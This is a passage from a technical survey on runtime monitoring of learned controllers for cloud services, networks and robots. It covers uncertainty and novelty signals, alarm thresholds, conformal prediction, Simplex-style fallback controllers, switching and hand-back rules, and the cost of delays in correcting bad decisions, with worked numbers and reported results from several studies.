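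$$U_V(s) = \sum_i \bigl|V_i(s) - \bar V(s)\bigr| .$$

Rotman and colleagues trained five networks for each kind of disagreement and discarded the two outputs furthest from the average before calculating the disagreement. Suppose the five value estimates are 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52. After 48 and 52 are discarded, the distances of the other three from their own average add up to a disagreement of 2. If the estimates are 20, 35, 50, 60 and 85, then 20 and 85 are discarded and the disagreement is about 27.

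Either kind of disagreement can reveal an ordinary load that the policy never learned to handle, which novelty detection cannot do. However, the networks share a design and a training set, so they may all agree on the same mistake.

### Turning a signal into an alarm

Isolated odd readings are common even under familiar conditions, so a monitor usually checks a window of recent steps and waits for several alarms in a row. Rotman and colleagues tested this approach on video streaming. Their novelty detector received the mean and standard deviation of the last ten throughput measurements for each of the latest $k$ steps. They set $k$ to 5 for recorded networks and 30 for synthetic ones, which varied more. The monitor stopped using the learned policy after $l = 3$ consecutive alarms. For the two disagreement signals, $k$ was 5, and the monitor raised an alarm when the variance of the disagreement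 within the window exceeded a threshold $\alpha$.

If disagreement jumps to a high level and stays there, its variance falls to zero once the jump has left the window, so a monitor for lasting shifts should check the level as well as the variance.

A longer window averages out more noise but takes longer to reflect a change. It also makes consecutive alarms less informative. With $k = 5$, each sample depends on the last 14 throughput measurements, so a single outlier affects the samples for 14 steps and could cause three alarms by itself.

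An example with assumed numbers shows why a seemingly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. A controller makes 17,280 decisions a day, one every five seconds. Once a day it meets unfamiliar conditions for 20 intervals. The detector flags 95% of unfamiliar intervals and only 5% of familiar ones. It therefore raises 19 correct flags and 863 false ones a day, and about 2% of its flags are correct. In general, if a share $p$ of intervals is unfamiliar, and the detector flags a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, the share of correct flags is

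$$\frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)} .$$

When $p$ is tiny, $f$ has to be tiny as well.

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm only after three flags in a row. If false flags are independent, a run of three begins 17,260 × 0.95 × 0.05³ ≈ 2 times a day. The unfamiliar episode still triggers an alarm almost every time, but after about 17 seconds on average instead of 5. One alarm in three is correct. Overlapping windows make false flags cluster, so the real number of false alarms would be higher.

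If the alarm threshold is too low, the monitor switches off the learned policy in conditions where it works best, and if it is too high, the policy stays in control after it has stopped being reliable. The right setting depends on how much performance the operator will give up for safety and on what happens after an alarm, such as a switch to a fallback controller.

Repeated checking creates a further problem, because even a small chance of a false alarm per check adds up over a day. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that limits the chance of any false alarm during a whole episode to a chosen level, no matter when monitoring stops. The monitor keeps a running measure of evidence that the system is breaking a stated safety condition, and raises an alarm when that measure crosses a threshold. With a level of 1% and one episode a day,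 there would be at most one false alarm in a hundred days on average. The safety condition comes from a barrier certificate, a mathematical function meant to show that the system will stay within safe limits, so an operator would first need such a function for the service. The limit on false alarms does not guarantee how soon the monitor will detect a real failure.

### The three signals on unfamiliar networks

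Rotman and colleagues tested their signals on Pensieve, the video-quality controller later used to test REGUARD. After an alarm, a simple rule based on the amount of video already downloaded took over from Pensieve. The score rewarded picture quality and penalized stalls and changes in quality.

The experiments used six datasets of network conditions. Two were recordings, one from 3G phones in Norway and the other from 4G phones in Belgium. In the other four, each throughput value was drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Training on each dataset and testing on each of the others gave 30 mismatched pairs. Scores were rescaled so that random choice scored 0 and the simple rule scored 1, which allowed comparison across datasets.

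Pensieve outperformed the simple rule on all six datasets when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. When tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, it usually did worse than the rule and sometimes worse than random choice.

A monitor that always switched to the simple rule would score very well if it were tested only on mismatched pairs. Rotman and colleagues therefore adjusted the thresholds of the two disagreement signals until all three monitored versions scored the same on familiar data. That score was higher than the simple rule's but lower than that of Pensieve without a monitor, because the monitors sometimes switched unnecessarily.

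On the mismatched pairs, all three monitors improved Pensieve's worst, mean and median scores. Novelty detection had the highest worst-case and mean scores, while value disagreement had the highest maximum. Policy disagreement had a much lower worst-case score than the other two, and its mean was below that of random choice. Its median was slightly the highest of the three, so it did well on many pairs but failed badly on a few.

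Rotman and colleagues conjecture that policy disagreement failed because several policies can be good in the same environment. One might buffer a lot of video while another takes more risks for a sharper picture. Such policies disagree even on familiar data, so the alarm threshold must be high to avoid constant false alarms, and the monitor then misses unfamiliar conditions. Value estimates avoid this problem because they all concern one policy. A robot may likewise have several valid ways to do a task. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* combines sequences of unfamiliar observations with a measure of action uncertainty designed to allow for these alternatives.

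Novelty detection switches to the simple rule whenever the inputs look unfamiliar, which is safe but gives up any gains Pensieve might have made. Value disagreement lets Pensieve continue on such inputs if the estimates agree.

Novelty detection was also the cheapest:

| Signal | Time per decision | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.5 ms | under 8 seconds |
| Policy disagreement | 3 ms | about 8 hours per policy |
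| Value disagreement | 4 ms | about 4 hours per value network |

All three are fast enough for video, where decisions are seconds apart, and for RAPID's 200 ms interval. Sage has only 10 ms per decision and already uses much of it, so an extra 4 ms would leave little time to spare.

The evidence for the ranking is narrow, and Rotman and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Only two of the 30 pairs move from one real network to another. The other 28 include at least one synthetic dataset, in which throughput at one moment is unrelated to throughput at the next. Real networks rarely behave like that, so the mismatch may have been unusually easy to detect. The novelty detector also had an advantage, because Rotman and colleagues lengthened its window for synthetic data after finding this necessary, but kept the other windows at five steps.

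### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

All three signals are meant to detect unfamiliarity or uncertainty, but an operator cares about missed targets. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, argue that detecting the two are separate problems. They trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Most changes made the resulting movements much less likely, judged against the training data. Yet the controller often kept the pole up, so a novelty alarm would have sounded in many runs that ended well. The controller coped with changes in mass on average, but did worse with stronger gravity and with some pole lengths.

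The false-alarm example has one correct alarm and two false ones a day. If only one in four of its unfamiliar episodes leads to a missed target, one alarm in twelve would precede a violation.

A controller can also make bad decisions when its readings are familiar, as when Park assigned small jobs to a slow server. One of the rules that Hè and colleagues derived from these failures applies when the job is among the smallest quarter, the slow server has a backlog, load is uneven and a particular fast server would be lightly loaded even after taking the job. None of these readings is unusual on its own. REGUARD's rules can still catch such states because they are based on lost performance rather than novelty. The rules check only the current state, so they need no window. However, they can flag only the kinds of failure that the earlier search found.

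Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, measured how well each signal predicts harm in a simulated local electricity network with 907 connection points. A learned controller sets the network's generators, batteries and transformers, and has to keep voltages and line loads within limits. The unfamiliar conditions included surges in demand, lost solar power, household data from London and manipulated sensor readings.

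The monitor uses a refined form of value disagreement. Each network predicts a whole distribution of future reward instead of one number. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the outcome depends on chance, and more training would not help. If they predict different distributions, the networks lack knowledge. With $P_1, \dots, P_B$ as the predicted distributions and $\bar P$ as their average, taken percentile by percentile, the disagreement is

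$$U(s,a) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} W_2(P_b, \bar P)^2 ,$$

where $W_2^2$ is the average squared gap between corresponding percentiles.

Zhang compared this signal with four novelty scores. All were good at telling unfamiliar episodes from familiar ones. The chance that a random unfamiliar episode scored higher than a random familiar one was 97–99% for value disagreement, depending on the number of networks, and 97–98% for the novelty scores. But they differed widely in how well they ranked unfamiliar episodes by harm:

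| Signal | Rank correlation with lost reward | Rank correlation with extra constraint cost |
|---|---|---|
| Value disagreement | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Four novelty scores | −0.22 to −0.16 | 0.04 to 0.11 |

The novelty scores therefore barely predict which unfamiliar episodes will cause violations. The difference probably arises because the reward in this system includes a penalty for violations, so the value networks estimate something close to the harm itself. Even so, a correlation of 0.46 leaves many episodes ranked in the wrong order.

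Zhang sets the threshold using calibration states in which the controller is known to do badly, choosing what share of them the monitor may miss. When the monitor was allowed to miss 10%, it handed 75.8% of held-out episodes to a conventional optimizer and removed 94.0% of the extra constraint cost in critical states. At 20%, it handed over 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the extra cost. Most of the protection came from handing most episodes to the optimizer. The scale of the disagreement also differs between separately trained sets of networks, so an operator has to set the threshold again after each retraining.

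### Predicting the violation itself

Lin and colleagues propose predicting whether the system will break its limit soon, whether or not its state is familiar. Applied to a server, their method would work as follows. Let $m_t$ be the smallest margin by which latency stays below its target over the next five intervals, with a negative value for a miss. A neural network predicts this margin as $\hat m_t$. The predictor can be wrong too, especially in unfamiliar states, so the monitor raises an alarm whenever

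$$\hat m_t < C_t ,$$

where $C_t$ is an allowance for error. If the predicted margin is 1.5 ms and the allowance is 2 ms, the alarm sounds even though the predictor expects the service to meet its target.

The allowance comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses a model's past errors to bound its next one. For a permitted error rate of $\delta = 10\%$, ordinary conformal prediction picks the allowance that would have covered 90% of the errors in a calibration set. It assumes that new data resemble the calibration data, which is false under a shift.

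Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, corrects the allowance as it goes. At each step, $C_t$ covers a share $1 - \delta_t$ of the errors recorded so far. Once the true margin is known, the monitor sets $e_t = 1$ if the prediction was too optimistic by more than the allowance, and $e_t = 0$ otherwise. It then updates

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t).$$

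Lin and colleagues use $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$. Each error lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0045, which tends to enlarge the allowance, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one error, so the error rate settles near 10%.

Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - \delta) = \frac{\delta_1 - \delta_{T+1}}{\gamma}.$$

If $\delta_t$ falls to zero or below, the allowance becomes unlimited and no error can occur, so $\delta_t$ never drops below $-\gamma$. With $\delta_1 = \delta$, the share of errors is therefore at most

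$$\delta + \frac{\delta + \gamma}{\gamma T},$$

or 10% plus $21/T$ with these settings. That is 20.5% after 200 steps and 10.1% after a day of five-second intervals. The argument makes no assumption about the data, so the limit holds under any shift.

The limit applies only to the long-run average, however, so the errors may all occur together. Starting from $\delta_t = 0.1$, the monitor could make 23 errors in a row before its allowance became unlimited. At five-second intervals, that is almost two minutes, which may cover an entire traffic surge.

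This error rate is also different from the share of violations the monitor misses. If violations follow only 1% of intervals, a monitor that predicts none of them could have an error rate of 1%, far below the permitted 10%. Testing is the only way to find out how many violations a monitor catches.

Lin and colleagues ran such tests on two simulated cars steered by reinforcement learning. The first was a small racing car that drove through corridors 1.5 metres wide, guided by 21 laser distance readings. Its unfamiliar conditions were missing or noisy readings. The second car drove on a two-lane track. It had trained with one other car present and was tested with up to five. In both cases the monitor predicted collisions up to five steps ahead.

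The system also stores sequences that it predicted badly, groups similar ones and trains an additional predictor on each group. During operation, it uses the predictor whose group best matches the recent past.

In the table, recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Monitor | Five readings missing: recall | Precision | Five other cars: recall | Precision |
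|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without allowance | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary conformal | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Adaptive with additional predictors | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

With five other cars, the adaptive allowance raised recall to 0.97, but almost half the alarms were false. With missing readings, it caught no more violations than the ordinary allowance. The improvement in that case came from the additional predictors, which also increased the average warning from 3.1 to 4.75 steps. But Lin and colleagues had trained those predictors on runs with the same kind of fault, so a recall of 0.56 is a better estimate for a fault that appears for the first time.

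In both conditions, robust conformal prediction, a variant that tolerates a limited shift, had lower recall than prediction with no allowance. The shifts were larger than its guarantee covers.

Some autoscalers now predict violations too. *SLO-Scaler* forecasts the request rate, the slowest response times and the probability of missing the target, each with a confidence interval, and uses the intervals to avoid scaling on weak evidence. Its developers tested it on a social-network application on Kubernetes, with load from recorded Alibaba traffic. *AAPA* (2025) classifies workloads as spiky, periodic, rising or steady, and adjusts its scaling according to its confidence. It had up to 50% fewer violations than the Kubernetes autoscaler, but used two to eight times the resources when spikes dominated. A simple rule with that much extra capacity might also have had fewer violations. Both systems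 estimate uncertainty about the workload, not whether a trained policy is still reliable.

A monitor on a server would also have poorer information than the one used with the simulated cars. Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor receives every position exactly, even when the controller's readings are missing or noisy. A monitor that receives the same delayed latency readings as the controller will also raise its alarms late.

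## Switching to a fallback controller

When a monitor raises an alarm, another controller has to take over, and the service's safety then depends on that controller. This arrangement is older than learned controllers. In the Simplex architecture, one controller performs well but can't be guaranteed safe, a second is simple and trustworthy, and a monitor switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while a system runs. The two controllers need not have the same abilities, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental to the design. On a server, for example, the learned controller can look for savings that the fallback ignores.

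There is no standard switching rule, so each operator has to design one. That means choosing a fallback, deciding what triggers the switch, checking that the fallback can still help when the switch is triggered, and deciding when to return control to the learned policy.

### Choosing the fallback

A robot's fallback controller can often stop the robot, but a server has no equivalent because requests keep arriving. The closest option is to give the main service the whole machine and suspend the background jobs. Less drastic fallbacks include a fixed rule such as the Kubernetes autoscaler's, a table of allocations for different loads, an optimizer that uses a model of the system, and the last settings that worked.

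*OnSlicing* falls back on a table of settings for each traffic level. To build the table, *OnSlicing* ran each network slice on a small testbed, identified the settings that affected it most, and searched for the combination that used the fewest resources while meeting the slice's requirement. In tests, the table had no violations but used 52% of resources on average, compared with 20% for the fully trained policy.

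A rule that uses few resources in normal operation may be a poor fallback. In the autoscaling tests of Zhang and colleagues, the Kubernetes rule had more than twice as many violations as PPO on bursty traffic. It also ran fewer replicas, averaging 2.0–3.0 across the workloads, compared with a reported 2.7–3.8 for the learned controllers. Switching from PPO to that rule at the start of a burst would probably have increased violations. When used as a fallback, the rule needs either a lower target for processor use than it would have as the main controller, or a minimum number of replicas. The extra replicas matter little if the fallback is rarely used.

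The change that makes a learned policy unreliable can also make its fallback fail. *Joint SLA Admission and Risk Allocation for Cloud Resource Provisioning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a controller that reserves processors and memory each hour and should run short of either in at most 5% of hours. The controller does not use reinforcement learning, but it has a fallback calibrated on past demand. Xu and colleagues then raised processor demand by 15% and memory demand by 25%. The cost in the table is a normalized total in which a unit of shortage counts five times as much as a unit of idle capacity.

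| Method after the shift | Hours with a shortage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated fallback | 72.28% | 0.309 |
| Last observed demand plus a buffer | 6.64% | 0.382 |
| Adaptive conformal method | 7.90% | 0.279 |

The calibrated fallback never changed its capacity during the 240-hour test, so it amounted to a fixed reservation that suited the old demand. The buffer rule and the adaptive conformal method both kept using new observations. The adaptive conformal method, which enlarges its safety margin after each shortage, cost 27% less than the buffer rule and had only slightly more shortages. Neither met the 5% limit, but the test was difficult because a capacity change took three hours to take effect and the next one had to wait more than six hours. A fallback for unfamiliar conditions should therefore respond to current load rather than rely on the same history as the policy it replaces.

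In Zhang's electricity network, the fallback is an optimizer that works from the network's physical equations, so it has no training distribution to leave. It can still fail if the equations no longer match the network, for example because cables have aged, or if an attacker has falsified the readings that both controllers use. Hodge and colleagues point out that nobody can assume safety guarantees hold outside the conditions a system's designers specified, and that applies to the fallback too. If no allocation can handle an overload, the operator has to turn some requests away.

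Going back to earlier settings is the easiest fallback to build. *When Online Adaptation of Resilience Policies Hurts* (2026) describes AdaptR4j, a learning controller that chooses the rules a program follows to retry failed calls or stop calling a struggling service. It reviews its choice every 60 seconds and, after three windows with very low reward, returns to the best policy it has seen so far. *SlicePlanner* (2026) presents a radio-slice controller that checks each change after making it and can undo it. In simulations that included unfamiliar traffic, this controller recovered faster than a reinforcement-learning controller.

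Undoing a change helps if the change caused the problem. If a surge in traffic caused the problem, the earlier allocation was meant for a lighter load and may do worse. Similarly, AdaptR4j's best policy so far may have performed well because of conditions that no longer hold.

### Deciding when to switch

An alarm about unfamiliar inputs can trigger the switch to a fallback controller. *OnSlicing* instead switches when a slice is in danger of using up its daily allowance of poor service.

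It divides the day into 96 slots of 15 minutes. The cost of a slot is the shortfall in performance as a share of the requirement, so a video slice that delivers 20 frames per second instead of 30 has a cost of 0.33. The average cost over the day may not exceed 5%, which gives a budget of 96 × 0.05 = 4.8. The fallback takes over for the rest of the day as soon as

$$\sum_{m=0}^{t} c_m + \mu_t + \eta\,\sigma_t \;\ge\; T\,C_{\max},$$

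where $c_m$ is the cost of slot $m$, $T$ is the number of slots and $C_{\max}$ is the 5% limit. A neural network predicts the cost that the fallback would incur from now until the end of the day, with mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$. The operator sets $\eta$ to determine how much the uncertainty counts.

Suppose the cost so far is 3.0, the predicted remaining cost is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. With $\eta = 1$, the sum is 4.6, which is below 4.8, so the learned policy keeps running. With $\eta = 2$, the sum is 5.0, so the fallback takes over.

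The prediction is for the fallback rather than the learned policy, so the learned policy may continue only while the fallback could still finish the day within budget. This is more sensible than waiting until the budget has run out, because the fallback may also use some of it at the evening peak.

The rule can still trigger the switch one slot too late, because it ignores the cost the learned policy might add in the next slot. In the example with $\eta = 1$, a complete failure in that slot would raise the cost so far to 4.0. The fallback would then add about 1.2, bringing the total to 5.2, which is over budget even though the prediction was right. Adding the largest possible cost of one slot to the left-hand side would prevent this but cause earlier switches.

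Because the daily budget limits an average, it also allows a complete outage of 72 minutes, or about three and a half hours of video at 20 frames per second. An operator whose target applies to every interval needs a trigger that works within each interval.

Liu, Choi and Han, who developed *OnSlicing*, later described a trigger for switching to a fallback controller in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Network Slicing* (2022). A neural network predicts whether the learned policy's current action will violate the service-level agreement, and if so, the fallback takes over. Violations reached 15% without switching but fell to about 1% with it.

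In *OnSlicing*, a larger standard deviation makes a switch more likely. In the later design, the fallback takes over only if the network predicts a violation "with high confidence", so the learned policy stays in control when the prediction is uncertain. The *OnSlicing* trigger is therefore safer for unseen states, where predictions are least certain.

### OnSlicing with and without switching

The developers compared four variants on a laboratory network while the policy was still learning. The network served three applications (augmented reality, video streaming and remote control of devices), with traffic modelled on records from the Italian province of Trento. Each 15-minute slot was shortened to five seconds in the experiment.

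| Variant | Average violation | Average resource use |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive switching | 0.06% | 29.07% |
| Switching only after the budget is spent | 0.33% | 30.81% |
| No switching | 2.94% | 29.64% |
| Predictive switching with a noisy predictor | 1.03% | 52.91% |

Most of the benefit comes from having a fallback at all, since even late switching removed almost nine-tenths of the violations. Prediction removed most of the rest. The protection added little resource use during learning, since the first three variants used nearly the same amount.

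The variant without switching was already fairly safe, because its policy had first learned to imitate the fallback and then received a growing penalty whenever it exceeded the limit. An agent with only a fixed penalty at times had violations of more than 30%. Switching might therefore matter more for a less carefully trained policy.

In the fourth variant, the developers added random noise with a variance of 1 to the prediction. Resource use rose to the level of the fallback alone, probably because a single prediction that is too high triggers a switch for the rest of the day. The rule makes 96 checks a day. If the noise is in the same units as the budget, the chance that it adds at least 2 to the sum is 2.3% in one check, but the chance that this happens at least once in a day is 89%.

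The noisy variant also had more violations than the one with no predictor, which is harder to explain. The policy may have learned too little. *OnSlicing* discards the slots run by the fallback when it trains the policy, so constant early switching would leave the policy with little experience of the later hours.

The predictor can be wrong even without added noise. The developers observed that it may be inaccurate in unseen states, in which case the fallback takes over late. In their example, the video slice has an abnormal spike in the twelfth slot. The fallback takes over and resource use climbs from about 20% to about 35%, but by then the slice has already slightly missed its requirement.

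The standard deviation should provide a margin for such errors, but it comes from the same network and may be too small in the states where they occur. The predictor also starts with data from days when the fallback was in control throughout. When a switch happens, the fallback takes over in whatever state the learned policy has produced, such as a long queue, which it may never have faced on its own. *OnSlicing* updates the predictor as new data arrive, but that helps only after the first switch into such a state.

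The comparison measures protection against a policy's exploratory actions during learning. The developers did not hold out any traffic pattern from training to test unfamiliar conditions, so the late switch in the video slice is the most direct evidence about such conditions.

The unit of the violation figures is uncertain too. The developers define a violation as a total cost above the limit, but a training round of 1,000 slots contains only about ten days for each of the three slices. One day with a violation on one slice should therefore count as about 3%, yet the highest peak they report for *OnSlicing* is 1%. The figures can be used to rank the variants, but 0.06% may not be the share of days, or of slots, with a violation.

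### Whether the fallback can still help

A fallback helps only if it takes over in a state from which it can keep the service within its target. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, make this condition exact for robots whose cameras may become unreliable. They define a recovery set $X_R$, a set of safe states that the system never leaves while a recovery policy $\pi_R$ is in charge:

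$$f\bigl(x,\ \pi_R(g(x)),\ w\bigr) \in X_R \quad \text{for every } x \in X_R \text{ and } w \in W .$$

Here $f$ gives the next state, $w$ is a disturbance such as wind, and $W$ is the set of disturbances the designer allows for. The recovery policy receives only $g(x)$, the measurements that remain reliable after the failure. For a drone, the states in which it stands on safe ground form a recovery set, and the recovery policy is to leave the motors off.

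The drone spends most of its time outside that set, so it also needs a way to get there. Model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Sinha and colleagues' version makes two plans each time. One pursues the task, and the other reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps despite any allowed disturbance. Both plans must begin with the same action, so the rest of the second plan is still valid if the monitor raises an alarm after that action.

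In one simulation, a drone's camera failed while the drone was using it to land. The drone always had a fallback plan ready, so it aborted the landing and flew away. A version that planned only the landing crashed. In another simulation, the drone had to cross a road, and its only fallback was to land. To keep that fallback usable, Sinha and colleagues' controller adjusted the drone's normal flight, slowing down before the road until it had found a plan that would take the drone safely to the other side. A version that began to look for a fallback only after the failure came down on the road.

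The same reasoning applies to a server. Suppose that extra replicas take $d$ seconds to start, that the running replicas can handle $\mu$ requests per second and that up to $\lambda$ may arrive. If $q$ requests are already waiting and the longest acceptable wait is $\tau$ seconds, the fallback can keep the service within its target only if

$$q + (\lambda - \mu)\,d \;\le\; \mu\,\tau .$$

The left-hand side is the queue when the new replicas are ready, and the right-hand side is the longest queue that the present replicas can clear in time. (This ignores random variation, and assumes that the fallback adds enough replicas to shrink the queue afterwards.)

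With four replicas that handle 20 requests per second each, 84 arrivals per second, a start-up time of 30 seconds and a wait limit of 2 seconds, the condition is $q + 120 \le 160$, so the fallback can keep the wait within the limit if no more than 40 requests are waiting. If demand jumped to 100 requests per second, the queue would grow by 600 during start-up, and four replicas would be too few even with an empty queue. The service would need a capacity of at least 93.75 requests per second before the jump, which requires five replicas. The learned policy should therefore never go below five replicas while such a jump is possible, even though four may be enough for the current load.

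A faster fallback can recover from more states. If the operator could raise capacity within 0.2 seconds by throttling background jobs, four replicas could handle the jump to 100 with up to 156 requests already waiting. On a shared machine, it makes sense to throttle background jobs first and then start replicas.

All such calculations depend on the assumed limits, so the guarantee no longer holds if a surge exceeds $\lambda$, which corresponds to a disturbance outside $W$. The model can also be wrong, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) found in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, using a wheeled robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. They worked out in advance the positions and headings from which each of two fallback controllers could bring the robot back. During the drive, the main controller could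 act only if its action would leave the robot in a state that at least one fallback could handle.

Jäger and colleagues tested this by reversing the main controller's steering. In a simulation that used the same equations as their calculations, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within a metre in 4,000 runs. With the same setting, the real robot strayed by as much as 11.4 metres. The calculations left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond.

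Looking ten steps ahead kept the real robot within the one-metre limit when it had either fallback alone. When it had both, it went straight to the faster fallback and then broke the limit three times, deviating by up to 1.11 metres. Only a look-ahead of 15 steps prevented violations in every configuration, with a largest deviation of 0.68 metres. In the simulation, a second fallback had let the main controller go further before a switch, but on the real robot it also introduced another way to fail.

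For an autoscaler, the comparable step is to measure how long replicas take to start on a busy cluster, then add a margin. The margin makes the fallback take over earlier and more often.

### Returning control

Before switching back to the learned policy, the operator needs to know that the service has recovered and that the policy is likely to act well again. Good latency alone is not sufficient evidence, since the latency may be good only because the fallback is running nine replicas where the learned policy would run five.

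The simplest solution is not to resume normal operation automatically after an alarm, and Sinha and colleagues' controller has no way to do so. In their simulations of an aircraft taxiing by camera, the fallback was to brake to a stop. With the system set to allow a 10% risk, none of the 900 test runs left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have failed, and the remaining stops were unnecessary. A stopped aircraft can wait for a person, but a busy service would have to keep running with the drawbacks of its fallback.

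*OnSlicing* returns control to the learned policy at the start of the next day, when the budget is full again. This prevents rapid switching, but the timing doesn't depend on whether the cause has gone. The fallback may run for another 20 hours after a 15-minute spike, and if traffic has changed lastingly, the learned policy still gets a new budget to use up every day.

Jäger and colleagues return control according to the state of the robot. They use a function $V(x)$ that grows with the robot's distance from its path and its error in heading, and a level $c$ below which a return is safe. The main controller resumes when

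$$V(x) \le \alpha\,c,$$

where $\alpha$ is less than 1, so that the robot has to be some way inside the safe region. This gap between the conditions for leaving and for returning is called hysteresis. It should stop the system from switching back and forth when the state hovers near the boundary, although values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 made no systematic difference in their simulations.

Hysteresis does not help if the main controller is still faulty. Jäger and colleagues tested the real robot on the gentlest curve with a ten-step look-ahead. In each test, they introduced five to ten faults but counted 25 to 28 interventions. A few may have been false alarms, but probably the fallback brought the robot back, the faulty controller resumed, and the fallback intervened again.

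A waiting period can limit these repetitions. If a policy's recent average reward falls too far below the best policy's, AdaptR4j does not select it again for 30 windows (half an hour). AdaptR4j can then retest the policy in case the fault has changed. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) instead reduces trust in the learned policy over time. The trust at step $t$ is $\lambda^t p$, where $p$ is the initial trust and $\lambda$ is a number below 1. With $p = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.99$, it is 0.33 after 100 steps and below 0.01 after 500. This suits a task that ends, such as driving to a destination, but a resource controller runs indefinitely, so its operator would have to reset the trust from time to time.

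Another option is to double the waiting period after each failed return. Suppose the learned policy is unreliable for four hours. With a fixed wait of five minutes, it could get control back nearly 50 times during that period. With waits of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes, it would get control back only five times. The drawback is that the fallback would stay in charge for over an hour after the policy became reliable again.

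During the wait, the operator can log what the learned policy would have done without carrying out its actions. If the policy keeps choosing two replicas when the load clearly needs six, there is no reason to try it on live traffic. The inputs should also look familiar again, according to whichever signal triggered the alarm, before the policy resumes control.

The handover can cause a violation. If the Kubernetes autoscaler starts only at the switch, it has no recommendations from the previous five minutes and may remove replicas immediately. It is safer to have the fallback calculate recommendations continuously and ignore them until it takes over. AdaptR4j addresses another handover problem by replacing all its settings in one operation and letting calls already in progress finish under the old ones.

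### The price in resources

If the fallback is in charge for a share $h$ of the time, average resource use is

$$u_{\text{learned}} + h\,(u_{\text{fallback}} - u_{\text{learned}}) .$$

*OnSlicing* reports average resource use of 20% for the trained policy and 52% for the fallback. At those rates, running the fallback a tenth of the time raises average use to about 23%, which is 16% more than the trained policy alone. Running it half the time loses half of the saving that justified a learned controller. If false alarms are frequent, it can therefore be better to use the simple fallback rule from the start.

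Averages also don't show how much capacity must be free when services switch. Suppose ten services on a cluster of 75 servers normally use six servers each and need nine in fallback. Five of them can switch at once, which uses all 75 servers. If a surge makes all ten switch, they need 90 servers, and some won't get all nine. The operator has to keep more servers idle or decide in advance which services get servers first.

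How often a production service would switch to the fallback is an open question. The results for *OnSlicing*, Xu and colleagues' controller and *SlicePlanner* come from a laboratory network and from simulations, and Jäger and colleagues used a single robot. AWARE, an autoscaler that Qiu and colleagues built for production clouds in 2023, focuses more on adapting the policy to new workloads. An operator can get a first estimate by running the monitor on live traffic with switching disabled. The log records how often and for how long the fallback would have taken over, but not whether it would have prevented the violations.

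## Shortening the delay before a bad decision is corrected

RAPID limits the damage from a bad decision in an unfamiliar state by letting the learned policy choose again 0.2 seconds later. Unlike a fallback, it leaves the policy in control.

### What a few seconds cost

Suppose a bad allocation leaves a service short of capacity, so that 200 more requests arrive each second than it can handle. The controller corrects the allocation after $d$ seconds, when $200d$ requests are waiting. The new allocation can handle 100 more requests per second than arrive, so the backlog takes another $2d$ seconds to clear. The service is therefore behind for $3d$ seconds. Plotted over time, the backlog forms a triangle with an area of

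$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3d \times 200d = 300\,d^2 ,$$

which is the total time that requests spend waiting.

| Delay before correction | Largest backlog | Time behind | Total waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1,000 requests | 15 s | 7,500 request-seconds |
| 1 s | 200 | 3 s | 300 |
| 0.2 s | 40 | 0.6 s | 12 |

Cutting the delay from 5 seconds to 0.2 reduces the time behind 25-fold and the total waiting time 625-fold.

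The example assumes that the queue starts empty, arrivals are steady, nobody gives up or resends a request, and the first correction is right and takes effect at once. It also counts any backlog as a violation. If the service can meet its target with up to 100 requests waiting, a correction after 0.2 seconds prevents the violation, while one after 5 seconds still leaves 13.5 seconds of violation.

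The spare capacity after the correction matters too. If the new allocation only matches the load, the backlog never clears. To clear it within $q$ seconds of the start of a shortfall of $a$ requests per second, the service needs a surplus of

$$b = \frac{a\,d}{q - d} .$$

With $a = 200$ and $q = 3$, the surplus is 100 requests per second if the controller reacts after 1 second, 400 after 2 seconds and 1,000 after 2.5 seconds.

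In *Nodens*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use an equivalent formula to decide how much extra processor time to give each part of an application after a surge. They tested applications made up of many small services that call one another. They raised the load by half, changed the mix of requests, or did both, and measured how long 99th-percentile latency took to return to its target. With ELIS, an existing controller that searches for good allocations, recovery took 24.6 to 84.4 seconds.

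In a further comparison, ELIS and the learned controller FIRM received the best allocations directly, including the extra capacity for clearing backlogs. ELIS still took on average 9.4 times the recovery target of 3 seconds, and FIRM took 7.9 times, so poor choices of allocation cannot explain the slow recoveries. Nodens met the target in all 18 tests, using 6.1% more resources than ELIS and 1.5% more than FIRM.

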